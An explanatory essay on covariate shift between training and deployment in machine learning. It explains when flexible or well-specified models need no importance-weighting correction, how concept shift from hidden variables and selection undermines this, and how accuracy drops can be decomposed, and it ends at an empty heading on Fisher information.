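# Covariate shift between training and deployment, and when flexible models can correct for it

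## What covariate shift is and why flexible models are offered as an answer

Covariate shift is a change in a predictive model's inputs (statisticians call them "covariates") between training and deployment, while the relation between input and output stays the same. Suppose a model learns to predict illness from the records of mostly young patients, and doctors then use it on mostly old ones. This is covariate shift if the same record implies the same risk in both groups. The usual worry is that the model will do worse on the new inputs. A common reply is that a sufficiently flexible model, trained on enough data, learns the relation itself and so needs no special correction. A theorem supports this reply under certain conditions, and much of the disagreement about covariate shift is over whether those conditions hold.

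### Inputs, outputs and losses

Supervised learning learns from examples that pair an input x with an output y. In a model of lung cancer risk, x could be a person's recent smoking habits and y whether that person has the disease five years later. The training distribution p gives the probability of each pair in the training data, and the deployment distribution q gives its probability where people use the model. Papers also call these the "source" and "target" distributions. Each distribution splits into two parts. For p, these are p(x), the frequency of each input, and p(y|x), the probability of each output given that input.

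A loss function assigns a number to each error. *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, a textbook chapter by Masashi Sugiyama and Motoaki Kawanabe, uses the two most common ones. For numerical outputs, it uses the squared loss, (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction. For yes-or-no outputs, it uses the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. A model's expected loss is its average loss over all the pairs that a distribution can produce, weighted by their probability, so the same model has separate expected losses under p and q.

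Some of that loss is unavoidable, because two people with identical habits can have different outcomes. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) gives the standard definitions for classification, in which the Bayes classifier has the lowest achievable error and excess risk is the gap between a model's error and that minimum. For a deployed model, the relevant excess risk is its expected deployment loss minus that of the best possible predictor.

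### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Under covariate shift, p(x) and q(x) differ while p(y|x) = q(y|x). Amos Storkey gives the example of a public smoking ban in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The ban changes how much people smoke, and so the distribution of inputs, but it doesn't change the risk for a person with given habits. The example has to leave out passive smoking, as Storkey does, because having fewer smokers around also lowers a non-smoker's risk, which changes p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an engineering example in which a vision model learns from daytime images and then has to work at night.

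Label shift is a change in the frequencies of the outputs while p(x|y) = q(x|y). Storkey's example is spam. Suppose a certain word occurs in a fixed 50% of spam messages and 5% of ordinary ones. If spam is 20% of all mail, a message containing the word has a 71% probability of being spam. If spam grows to 70% of all mail, that probability rises to 96%. Only the proportions of spam and ordinary mail have changed, but this changes p(y|x), so it is not covariate shift.

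In concept shift, the relation between x and y changes, so p(y|x) and q(y|x) differ. For example, people of the same age and education may be more likely to have a job in one American state than in another, so a model trained in one state to predict employment from these facts will learn the wrong relation for the other. The safety survey uses the term only for cases where p(x) stays fixed, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that p(y|x) change. The second definition is more useful because real shifts tend to involve changes in both.

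### Why accuracy can fall without any failure of learning

Covariate shift leaves the best possible predictor alone. To see why, write r(x, a) for the average loss from giving the answer a at the input x. A predictor f then has the expected deployment loss

Σ q(x) × r(x, f(x)), summed over all inputs x.

The term r(x, a) depends only on the probabilities of the outputs at x, which are the same in training and deployment. A predictor that can give any answer at any input can minimise r separately at each one. Under 0/1 loss the best answer is the most probable output, and under squared loss it is the mean output. How common x is doesn't affect that choice, so the rule that is best under p is also best under q, at least for inputs that occur in both.

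Even the best possible predictor can lose accuracy under covariate shift, because accuracy is an average over inputs. Suppose the best achievable accuracy is 95% on clear photographs and 70% on blurred ones. If the training inputs are 80% clear and 20% blurred, the best possible predictor scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. If deployment reverses the proportions, the same predictor scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%. Its accuracy falls by 15 points, although its excess risk is zero in both cases. Retraining or using a more flexible model would not recover those points, but a camera that takes clearer photographs might.

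Now suppose a model has learned imperfectly and is 95% accurate on clear photographs and 60% on blurred ones. It scores 88% in training conditions and 67% in deployment, a fall of 21 points. Fifteen of those points come from the higher share of blurred photographs. The other six come from imperfect learning, since the model's excess risk grows from 2 points to 8. Someone who sees only the 88% and 67% cannot tell how much of the fall comes from each source.

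The split between unavoidable error and learning error is simplest when the noise is equal everywhere. In *Lecture 3*, slides for a course at Columbia, Tian (2024) bounds the expected squared error of a linear regression by two terms. One is the noise variance σ², which more data cannot reduce, and the other is a learning error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number n of examples grows. A shift cannot raise σ² when it is the same at every input, so any increase in loss comes from the learning error.

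Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict employment. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. To diagnose such a drop, they take the training inputs' distribution p(x) and the deployment inputs' distribution q(x), and construct a third, s(x), proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where an input is common in both places. They first move the inputs from p to s and keep the training relation between inputs and outcomes, which measures the effect of any extra weight on people the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia. Next, they keep the inputs at s and switch to the deployment relation, which isolates concept shift. Finally, they move the inputs from s to q, which brings in people rarely or never seen in training.

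Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each cause of the drop. If familiar but hard cases account for it, they suggest refitting the model with more weight on those cases. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, they suggest collecting new labels from Maryland or adding input variables. If unfamiliar people account for it, they suggest a survey aimed at those people. This breakdown is much more informative than a single accuracy figure, but it does not measure excess risk, because "hard" here means hard for the current model, and an input can be hard either because its outcome is noisy or because the model learned it badly.

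### Model families

A model family is the set of functions, or of conditional distributions, that a learning method can output. For example, the straight lines θ₁x + θ₂ are a family, and learning means choosing θ₁ and θ₂. A family is well-specified if it contains the true relation between x and y, and misspecified if it does not. Sugiyama and Kawanabe think that in practice every family is misspecified to some degree, because we don't know enough to specify the right one. They also think there is little to say about a hopelessly wrong family, such as straight lines for a wildly fluctuating curve, and they focus on families that are approximately right.

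An over-parameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, but this does not guarantee that the model family is well-specified, meaning that it contains the true relation. For example, a polynomial of degree nine or less can fit any ten points with different inputs exactly, but if the true relation is a step that jumps from 0 to 1, no polynomial equals it. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) makes the general point that misspecification also occurs in over-parameterised models.

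### Where the claim comes from

Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper dealt with sample surveys and designed experiments, where the mix of people or conditions observed differs from that in the population of interest. Shimodaira asked how much each observation should count when fitting a model. He showed that if the model family is misspecified, the best weight for very large samples is the input's density in the population divided by its density in the sample, now known as the importance weight. If the family contains the truth, it is best to count every observation equally, as in ordinary fitting. For moderate samples, the best weighting lies somewhere between the two, and he proposed a criterion for choosing it.

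His second result leads easily to the advice to pick a family so large that it must contain the truth, and to forget about weights. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) report an existing criticism of their field, without naming the critics, that using "a complex enough model can settle the problem". They agree that covariate shift matters for fitting parameters only when the family is misspecified. But they object that, with finite data, a very complex model has a huge variance, meaning that a fresh training sample would produce a quite different fit, so in practice one has to choose a model that is complex enough but not too complex.

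Covariate shift also affects that choice. The usual method is cross-validation, which sets aside part of the training data and scores each candidate on it, but the part set aside still follows p. In the photograph example, suppose one model scores 95% on clear images and 60% on blurred ones, while a rival scores 91% and 69%. The first model wins by 88% to 86.6% on the data set aside but loses by 67% to 73.4% in deployment. Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that one needs importance weights to choose the model even if one does not need them to fit it. Their argument is compatible with Shimodaira's theorem, but it implies that no one can act on the theorem without first solving a problem of model choice.

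The 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues covers the full dispute. Storkey sided largely with the critics. He argued that if a model of p(y|x) is right, other people's smoking habits do not affect the prediction for a person whose habits are known. In his view, weighting saves computation by allowing the use of a simple model that fits well only where the deployment inputs lie.

Matthias Hein ran a small experiment in the same volume. He arranged four squares in a two-by-two checkerboard, with one class on each diagonal and no noise, so a perfect classifier would make no errors. One square held 10% of the inputs in training and 70% in the test. With 200 training points, a linear classifier had an error of 28.8% on the training distribution and 72.4% on the test distribution, much worse than guessing. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel, which is flexible enough to approach the best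 possible error as data accumulate, went from 5.3% to 7.9%. No straight line can separate the two classes, and errors in a square that held few of the training inputs raise the error rate much more when most test inputs fall there. The result supports the case for flexible models, but in a very easy setting with two dimensions, no noise, and training points in every square.

In the comments that close the book, Shimodaira agreed that a complicated enough model avoids the problem, but added that good models of modest size are hard to find outside very simple applications. Shai Ben-David was harsher, writing that the assumption of a fixed relation between inputs and labels is "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts what that relation may look like. In realistic problems, the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples, so hardly any input appears in both the training and the test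 sample. A training sample in which every label is 1 and a test sample in which every label is 0 are then consistent with one fixed relation. This objection seems the hardest for advocates of flexible models to meet, because a larger model family restricts the relation less.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, brought the claim into the AI safety literature. One of the problems is how to make a system behave reasonably on inputs unlike those it trained on, and recognise when it is doing badly. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. One possible approach is to use a well-specified model family, for which a single model is optimal under both the training and deployment distributions and the only remaining concern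 is error from a finite sample. The paper acknowledges that model families are often misspecified in practice, but suggests that very expressive ones might overcome this, such as kernel methods, Turing machines (all possible computer programs) and sufficiently expressive neural networks.

Amodei and colleagues call this only a possibility, and they describe its limits. Even if the family consists of all Turing machines, a finite amount of data allows one to learn only among machines up to a certain description length. If the program that describes the true relation is longer than that, the family is in effect misspecified again. They add that there may be no program that describes the true relation at all. A standard counting bound shows how much data is enough for a given program length. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 1,000 bits, so about 70,000 noise-free examples are enough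 to be 95% confident that any of them that fits all the training data has an error rate below 1%. Doubling the maximum program length roughly doubles the number of examples. The 1% refers to the training distribution, so the guarantee does not carry over to a shifted one.

Their other reservation applies to every method that assumes covariate shift, flexible or not. The assumption is strong, and it cannot be tested with few or no labelled examples from deployment. If it is false, a system may fail without the people who rely on it seeing any sign of this in its inputs or reported confidence.

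*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) later proved that ordinary, unweighted fitting is optimal for a large set of well-specified problems. But according to the 2023 paper on importance weighting, most of the work that finds correction unnecessary for flexible models also assumes that the model family contains the truth. Its agreement with Shimodaira is therefore expected, and does not show that flexible models satisfy this assumption.

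The claim that a flexible model needs no correction therefore depends on four conditions:

1. The relation between input and output is the same in training and deployment.
2. The model family contains that relation, or comes close enough for the purpose.
3. The training data cover the inputs that occur in deployment. Where they do not, according to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), even the question whether the relation has changed is ill-defined.
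4. The training procedure, working from a finite sample, picks the right function out of the family. The best classifier stays best under covariate shift, but a learned approximation to it can be arbitrarily bad on the new inputs, as *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) points out. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a typical way for this to happen: a network relies on a shortcut feature that is easy to learn and usually agrees with the right answer in training, and the agreement then breaks down in deployment.

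## When the relation between input and output stays the same

Whether p(y|x) stays fixed depends on the process that produces the data, not on the size of the model family. If the relation differs in deployment, even a model that has learned the training relation perfectly will make systematic errors, and more training data of the same kind will not remove them. An argument that the relation is stable has to draw on knowledge of what causes what, how examples enter the dataset, and which relevant facts the dataset leaves out.

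### Inputs that cause the output

The best general reason to expect the relation to stay the same is that the inputs cause the output. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) treats the simplest case, with one cause, one effect and no hidden common cause. It calls the distribution of the effect given the cause a "mechanism", and assumes that the mechanism contains no information about how often each value of the cause occurs. If those frequencies change, there is then no reason to expect the mechanism to change too. The paper's example is predicting splicing patterns (how cells cut and rejoin genetic messages) from genomic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the basic machinery has probably stayed the same, so a model that captures it in one species has some chance of working in another.

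When x is the cause and y the effect, the mechanism is p(y|x), and a change in the inputs is a covariate shift. Storkey's smoking ban example fits this pattern. Calling the change a covariate shift assumes that the mechanism is independent of the input, which Schölkopf and colleagues defend mainly for mechanisms of nature. The assumption looks weaker in economic data, where one event can change both. A recession, for example, changes who applies for a loan and how likely a given applicant is to repay it.

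Many prediction tasks infer a cause from its effect, which Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, the label causes the input, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. Here p(x|y), the way people draw each digit, stays stable. A change in how often each digit appears is a label shift, which generally changes p(y|x), as in the spam example.

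Suppose an instrument's reading x is a true quantity y plus noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. If y is spread evenly between 0 and 2 in training, a reading of 2 means y lies between 1.5 and 2, and the best guess under squared loss is 1.75. If y is spread evenly between 0 and 4 in deployment, the same reading means y lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the best guess is 2. The relation from x to y that a model has to learn has changed, even though the instrument works the same way.

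This matters more when the inputs are ambiguous. A clearly written 7 is a 7 however common 7s are. But some scrawls are equally likely whether the writer means 1 or 7. Such a scrawl has a 50% probability of being a 7 if the two digits are equally common, and 90% if 7s are nine times as common as 1s. The direction of causation can depend on what the label records. If y is the digit the writer intended, y causes x. If y is an annotator's judgment of the image, x causes y, and the relation stays the same as long as annotators keep to the same standards.

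### How examples enter the dataset

A dataset is usually a selection from some larger population. Write s = 1 for an example that gets in. Bayes' rule shows that the relation between input and output among the selected examples is the original p(y|x) multiplied by the ratio

P(s = 1|x, y) / P(s = 1|x).

If selection depends only on x, these two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. A survey that reaches too many young people therefore doesn't change the relation between input and output, as long as age is one of the inputs and the people it reaches at each age are typical in other respects.

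Selection that depends on the output y changes the relation between input and output. Suppose 10% of people with a certain medical record have a disease, and a registry includes every ill person but only one in nine healthy people. The registry then holds equal numbers of ill and healthy people with that record, so a model that fits it perfectly estimates their risk at 50% instead of the true 10%.

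Selection can also depend on a common effect of x and y. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré) gives the example of predicting cholesterol from blood pressure with data from patients selected for complaints of chest pain. A model fitted to these data by maximum likelihood overestimates cholesterol at every level of blood pressure.

They also prove a general bound on error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones and grows as the two move apart. They measure concept shift as the information that y adds, once x is known, about whether an example went into training. The training error and the deployment error then add up to at least the concept shift divided by 1 − α, where α is the smaller of the two shares of examples that go to training and to deployment. So if there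 is any concept shift, a model flexible enough to bring its training error to zero must have a positive error in deployment. Flexibility does harm here in the sense that a more flexible model reproduces the selection bias more faithfully.

### Variables that nobody recorded

The most common threat to a stable relation is probably a hidden variable. Fix a single input x, and suppose that y also depends on a variable u that the dataset leaves out. In training and deployment alike, the probability that y = 1 is 0.1 if u = 0 and 0.9 if u = 1. If u = 1 has probability 0.2 in training, then

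p(y = 1|x) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

If u = 1 has probability 0.8 in deployment, then

q(y = 1|x) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

The best prediction at x changes from 0 in training to 1 in deployment. A model that has perfectly learned the training relation predicts 0, which is wrong 26% of the time in training and 74% of the time in deployment. Predicting 1 would be wrong only 26% of the time in deployment, but nothing in the training data supports that prediction.

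A cautious compromise does not avoid the problem either. If training and deployment each supply half the examples, the bound of Federici and colleagues implies that the training and deployment errors in this case must sum to at least 0.24 (in natural-logarithm units). A predicted probability of 0.5 achieves this minimum, with an error of 0.12 in each setting. A prediction of 0.26 has no error in training but an error of 0.50 in deployment.

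Recording u solves the problem by turning the concept shift into a covariate shift. The input is now the pair (x, u), and the probability of y given the pair is the same in training and deployment. Only the frequencies of the pairs differ. The rule "predict u" is wrong 10% of the time in both settings. A hidden variable causes concept shift in this way only if it affects y among people with the same x and its frequency among those people changes.

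Corfield's *Projection and Projectability* points out that a dataset shift can arise because someone mistakenly ignored a feature of how the data were collected, and that including the feature would leave only a covariate shift. A trivial way to do this is always available, which is to add an input that marks each example as "training" or "deployment". This makes p(y|x) the same in both settings by definition, but a model that treats the two marks as far apart cannot learn anything about deployment from the training data. A useful extra input has to explain the difference between the two settings and still take many of the same values in both, since every added input can reduce the overlap between them.

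Sometimes a substitute for u will do. Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies*, consider a model that learns to predict disease from patient records at one hospital and then moves to another, where patients have different incomes. Income affects both diagnosis and how often people can afford a visit, so neither p(y|x) nor p(x|y) is stable. If only the distribution of income u has changed, the new relation is

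q(y|x) ∝ Σ p(y|x, u) × p(u|x) × q(u)/p(u), summed over all values of u.

Nobody observes u, but Kusner and colleagues prove that one can still recover q(y|x) if the training data include two further variables: a proxy for income, such as the patient's region, and a physician's summary that links the record to the disease. They need only unlabelled records from the second hospital. However, the conditions are demanding. All variables must be discrete, u can have no more categories than the record or the proxy, and every income level in the new hospital must occur in the old one. Any link between record and disease must also pass through the summary or income. They note that the problem is impossible without some assumptions of this kind.

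### Why unlabelled data cannot test the assumption

Two deployments of a yes-or-no classifier can have exactly the same inputs but opposite labels. If the labels in the first follow the training relation and the model is right 90% of the time there, it is right 10% of the time in the second. Its predictions and confidence scores are identical in both, because they depend only on the inputs and on what it learned in training. A monitor that uses only inputs, predictions and confidence scores must therefore raise an alarm in both deployments or in neither, so the model can fail without any warning. *Explanation Shift* (2023) credits Garg and colleagues and Chen and colleagues with theorems on the impossibility of predicting a model's degradation.

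Complete reversal is an artificial case, but the same difficulty arises in the spam example from the previous section. A word occurs in 50% of spam and 5% of other mail, and spam is 20% of the training mail, so 14% of training messages contain the word. Suppose that 36.5% of messages in deployment contain it. An engineer who assumes covariate shift keeps p(y|x) fixed, so a message without the word still has a 12% probability of being spam. A colleague who assumes label shift keeps p(x|y) fixed and solves 0.5π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.365 for the share of spam π. This gives π = 70%, and the same message then has a 55% probability of being spam. The two would treat the message differently, although both assumptions fit the unlabelled mail exactly.

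Causal knowledge supports the colleague's view, since the decision to send spam comes before the choice of words. But this knowledge comes from outside the data. Corfield connects the problem to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, in which a thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support conflicting predictions about the colour of emeralds first seen after that date. Corfield answers that we expect them to be green because of what we know about minerals and light.

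Comparing training and deployment inputs is a poor way to test whether the relation between input and output has changed, because either can change without the other. In the hidden-variable example, the best prediction can flip while the distribution of x stays exactly the same. Conversely, Corfield imagines a set of handwritten digits in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of training images and 20% of test images. This large covariate shift is harmless if the pixel has nothing to do with which digit the image shows.

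Covariate shift is most plausible in the causal case. But if the mechanism really is independent of the inputs, extra unlabelled inputs contain no information about p(y|x), as Schölkopf and colleagues point out. Extra inputs can be informative in the anticausal case, as the colleague's calculation of π shows, but only if we already assume that p(x|y) is stable.

### What a few deployment labels can settle

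A small number of labels can be enough to tell whether the spam example is covariate shift or label shift. Among 20 messages without the word, about 2 should be spam under covariate shift and 11 under label shift. A few labels are enough because the expected spam rates differ greatly for a kind of message that is common in both settings.

A random sample of labeled deployment examples can also be used to estimate the model's accuracy. With 250 labels and an accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error is about six points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point drop. Testing whether the relation between input and output has changed requires comparing labels for inputs that occur in both training and deployment. A clear difference refutes the assumption of covariate shift, while agreement supports it only for the kinds of input in the sample and only for differences large enough for the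 sample to detect.

Averages can also hide a change that matters. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Despite the small difference, the model may be much less accurate for some group of patients in the second hospital. The paper's method tests whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance in any group above a chosen size, with separate tests for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between input and output. A yes-or-no test needs less data than estimating the loss in every group, and it can detect that an affected group exists without identifying all of its members.

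A fall in accuracy can have several causes, and one way to identify the cause is by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) applies this method to credit scores that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It first tests whether a changed mix of borrowers or a covariate shift can explain the decline, then attributes the rest to a change in the relation between input and output. The remainder suggests such a change, but it also includes any errors from the earlier steps, such as those caused by badly estimated importance weights or by kinds of borrowers missing from the training data.

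### Splitting a loss into two parts

With labels from both settings, one can try to split the loss directly. Let L_p(x) be a model's average loss at x under the training relation, and L_q(x) its average loss there under the deployment relation. Singh and colleagues give the standard formula for the increase in expected loss:

Σ [q(x) − p(x)] × L_p(x) + Σ q(x) × [L_q(x) − L_p(x)], summed over all inputs x.

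The first sum, the covariate part, gives the effect of changing the inputs while keeping the training relation between input and output. The second, the concept part, gives the effect of changing that relation while keeping the deployment inputs.

The split depends on the order of these steps. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of city residents in both training and deployment, and for 30% of rural residents in training but 50% in deployment. If the share of rural residents rises from 20% to 80%, the error rate rises from 14% to 42%, an increase of 28 points. The formula assigns 12 of these points to the inputs and 16 to the relation. Changing the relation first assigns 24 to the inputs and 4 to the relation. The method of Cai and colleagues, which compares the two relations on a distribution of inputs common to training and deployment, assigns 18 and 10. The relation therefore accounts for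 57%, 14% or 36% of the same increase. All three figures are calculated correctly, so published percentages need to be read alongside the method that produced them.

Cai and colleagues first tested their method on shifts they built themselves, so they knew what result to expect. In the employment example, they deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so omitting it created a hidden variable of the kind described above. The method attributed 6.3 points of the fall in accuracy to the changed relation and about 2 points to changed inputs, each with a standard error of a point or less. When they added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

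In a second test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and almost none to a change in the relation between input and output. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The method's results indicated the right remedy in both cases, even though the two cases call for opposite remedies.

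Their third experiment used satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and deployment images from 2016 onwards. They used the features that a neural network computes from each image as the input. For an ordinary network, changes in the features accounted for 7.4 points of lost accuracy, and changes in the relation between features and label accounted for none. They then examined a network trained with a method called DANN, which pushes the network towards features that look the same in training and deployment. The loss from changed features fell to 1.7 points, but the loss from a changed relation rose to 5.3, so the total hardly improved. The matched features probably left out information needed to predict the label, and that information then acted as a hidden variable. The same images can therefore show a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on which information the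 model's features keep.

### How common concept shift is in real data

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition on a larger scale. They assembled five tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as census records) and compared 22 learning algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations. To split each loss, they used XGBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees. Among 169 pairs of training and deployment populations with a fall in accuracy of more than 8 points, 87.2% owed over half of the fall to a changed relation. (The paper's introduction gives this share as 80%.) They examined seven pairs in detail:

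| Prediction | Training → deployment | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
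| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The first and last rows show that falls of similar size can have very different causes. Income prediction lost between 10 and 12 points in both. In Puerto Rico, almost all of the loss came from a changed relation between input and output, but among older Californians none of it did. However, Liu and colleagues created the Californian shift artificially, by changing the mix of ages, because the natural shifts in their data were mostly concept shifts.

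The results suggest that flexibility is not enough. Methods based on many decision trees were among the most accurate in deployment in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods did. They seem to have done better in deployment mainly because they fitted the training population better.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain most of the concept shifts, and they investigated one case. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation between input and output changed mainly among people with a college education in jobs such as management, finance and teaching. These jobs require communication, and people in Puerto Rico mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census data. This reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. Accuracy in California barely changed, from 81.4%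 to 81.5%, so someone who tested the new variable only on Californian data would probably have discarded it. The same variable gave no significant improvement in South Dakota.

Adding 250 labeled examples from Puerto Rico improved accuracy more when they came from the group with the largest change in the relation between input and output than when they were chosen at random. Finding that group requires some labels from deployment.

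*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later and larger version of the study, covered eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods by its August 2025 revision. Concept shift was still the most common kind, and algorithms designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

These figures may not apply to other kinds of data. The study of 169 pairs counted only large losses, mostly between places, and its income data had only nine input variables. Liu and colleagues expect strong concept shifts to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person would need to assign the label. The ordinary network's result on satellite images is consistent with this, but it is a single case.

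*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* takes a different approach, meant for cases where the training and deployment inputs do not overlap. It pairs training inputs with nearby deployment inputs and measures concept shift by how much the labels in each pair differ. The deployment error is at most the training error plus one term for the distance between the inputs and another for the difference between the labels. Because these terms split an upper limit on the error, the method can't show how much of an actual loss each kind of shift caused. It also needs labels from deployment.

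The paper applies the method to a public contest to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, with 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. A neural network trained on 60 families did badly on many of the other 120, and the paper attributes this to a large concept shift between families. That may be right, but the measure can be high even when there is no concept shift. Suppose that y = x everywhere, with training inputs between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs between 1 and 2. Partners are then 1 apart on average, and so are their labels, which the method counts as a concept shift of 1. Random noise in the labels can inflate the estimate further. If enzyme families have different inputs, some of the measured concept shift could therefore come from the difference in inputs, even if the relation is the same.

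## Why a model that contains the true relation needs no correction

If the relation between input and output stays the same and the model family contains that relation, ordinary unweighted fitting has the right target for deployment, whatever the deployment inputs are. This theorem is the basis for the claim about flexible models, and its proof takes a few lines.

### The argument, one input at a time

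The best possible predictor can be set separately at each input, but within a model family, changing the prediction at one input usually changes the predictions at others. Changing the slope of a straight line to fit one input better, for example, can make it fit another worse, so the best compromise would seem to depend on how common each input is.

No compromise is necessary if the family contains the truth. Take a family of models that give a probability f(y|x; β) to each output, where β stands for the model's parameters, and write β* for the parameters that give the true relation. The log-loss is −log f(y|x; β), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the output that occurred. Maximum likelihood chooses the β with the lowest average log-loss on the training data. At a fixed input x, the expected log-loss of β exceeds that of β* by

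D(x) = Σ p(y|x) × log [p(y|x) / f(y|x; β)], summed over all outputs y.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = f/p shows that −D(x) is at most Σf − Σp = 1 − 1 = 0. The equality condition also means that D(x) is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones.

For example, suppose 20% of people with a certain record are ill. A model that predicts a 20% risk for them has an expected log-loss of 0.500. Predicting 10% gives a loss of 0.545, and predicting 50% gives 0.693.

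The expected deployment loss of β exceeds that of β* by Σ q(x) × D(x) over all inputs x. For the training loss, p(x) replaces q(x). Since no D(x) is negative, the sum cannot be negative for any distribution of inputs, so β* minimises the expected loss under every distribution, including p and q. Tian presents the argument in this form and traces it to Shimodaira.

Suppose the true risk of illness is 10% for young patients and 40% for old ones. A model family that allows a separate risk for each group has its best fit at those values, whatever the mix of ages in the data. A family that allows only one risk for everybody has its best fit at 16% if four-fifths of patients are young, and at 34% if four-fifths are old. The mix therefore matters only for the second family, which does not contain the true relation.

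Squared loss works the same way. At each x, the expected squared error of a prediction f(x) exceeds the minimum by (f(x) − m(x))², where m(x) is the true mean of y. So the family only has to contain m, and only the mean has to stay the same in deployment. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, start from this weaker assumption, which allows the outputs to be noisier in deployment than in training. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) points out that if the family contains m, minimising the ordinary training loss leads, as the sample grows, to the model with the lowest deployment loss.

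### When the training inputs leave the answer open

β* minimises the expected training loss, but other values of β may do so too. Any β whose predictions match the true relation at every training input has the same expected training loss as β*, even if its predictions are badly wrong at inputs that occur only in deployment. The training inputs must therefore identify the parameters, at least as far as the deployment predictions depend on them.

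The simplest failure occurs when an input never varies in training. Suppose every patient in a trial takes 10 mg of a drug, and blood pressure falls by 5 points on average. The model family for the fall is a + b × dose, which contains the true relation. The trial shows only that a + 10b = 5. One solution is a = 5 and b = 0, which predicts a fall of 5 points at a dose of 20 mg. Another is a = 0 and b = 0.5, which predicts 10 points. Neither more patients on 10 mg nor importance weights would help to decide between them, because both solutions make the same prediction for every patient in the trial and so fit the data equally well under any weighting.

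Something other than the data must then determine which of the relations that fit is chosen. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the true relation is the simplest one that fits. An experiment with an image generator motivated the study. The images showed circles that were large or small and red or blue, on a light or dark background, which makes eight combinations. After training on four of them, the generator also produced accurate images of the other four.

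To see why, the researchers trained small networks to copy three numbers from input to output, again with examples from only four of the eight corners of a cube. An ordinarily trained network copied correctly at the other four corners too. They then trained other networks to copy at the first four corners and do something else at the rest. These networks had larger weights, so by that measure the correct solution was the simplest.

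The theorem covers a method that adds a complexity penalty to the training loss. If the true relation is simpler than every rival by a fixed margin, the excess risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. When the penalty is the sum of squared parameters, the method sets to zero any coefficient that the training data do not constrain, which is correct if the true coefficient is zero.

Whether the truth is the simplest solution can depend on how the problem is written. In the drug trial, the solution with the smallest a² + b² predicts a fall of about 9.95 points at 20 mg. But if the researchers record each dose as its difference from 10 mg, the smallest solution has a slope of zero and predicts a fall of 5 points. Both versions use the same family of straight lines and the same patients. The theorem is sound, but it relies on an assumption about simplicity in place of data from the missing doses.

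### Fisher information and the cost of a shift

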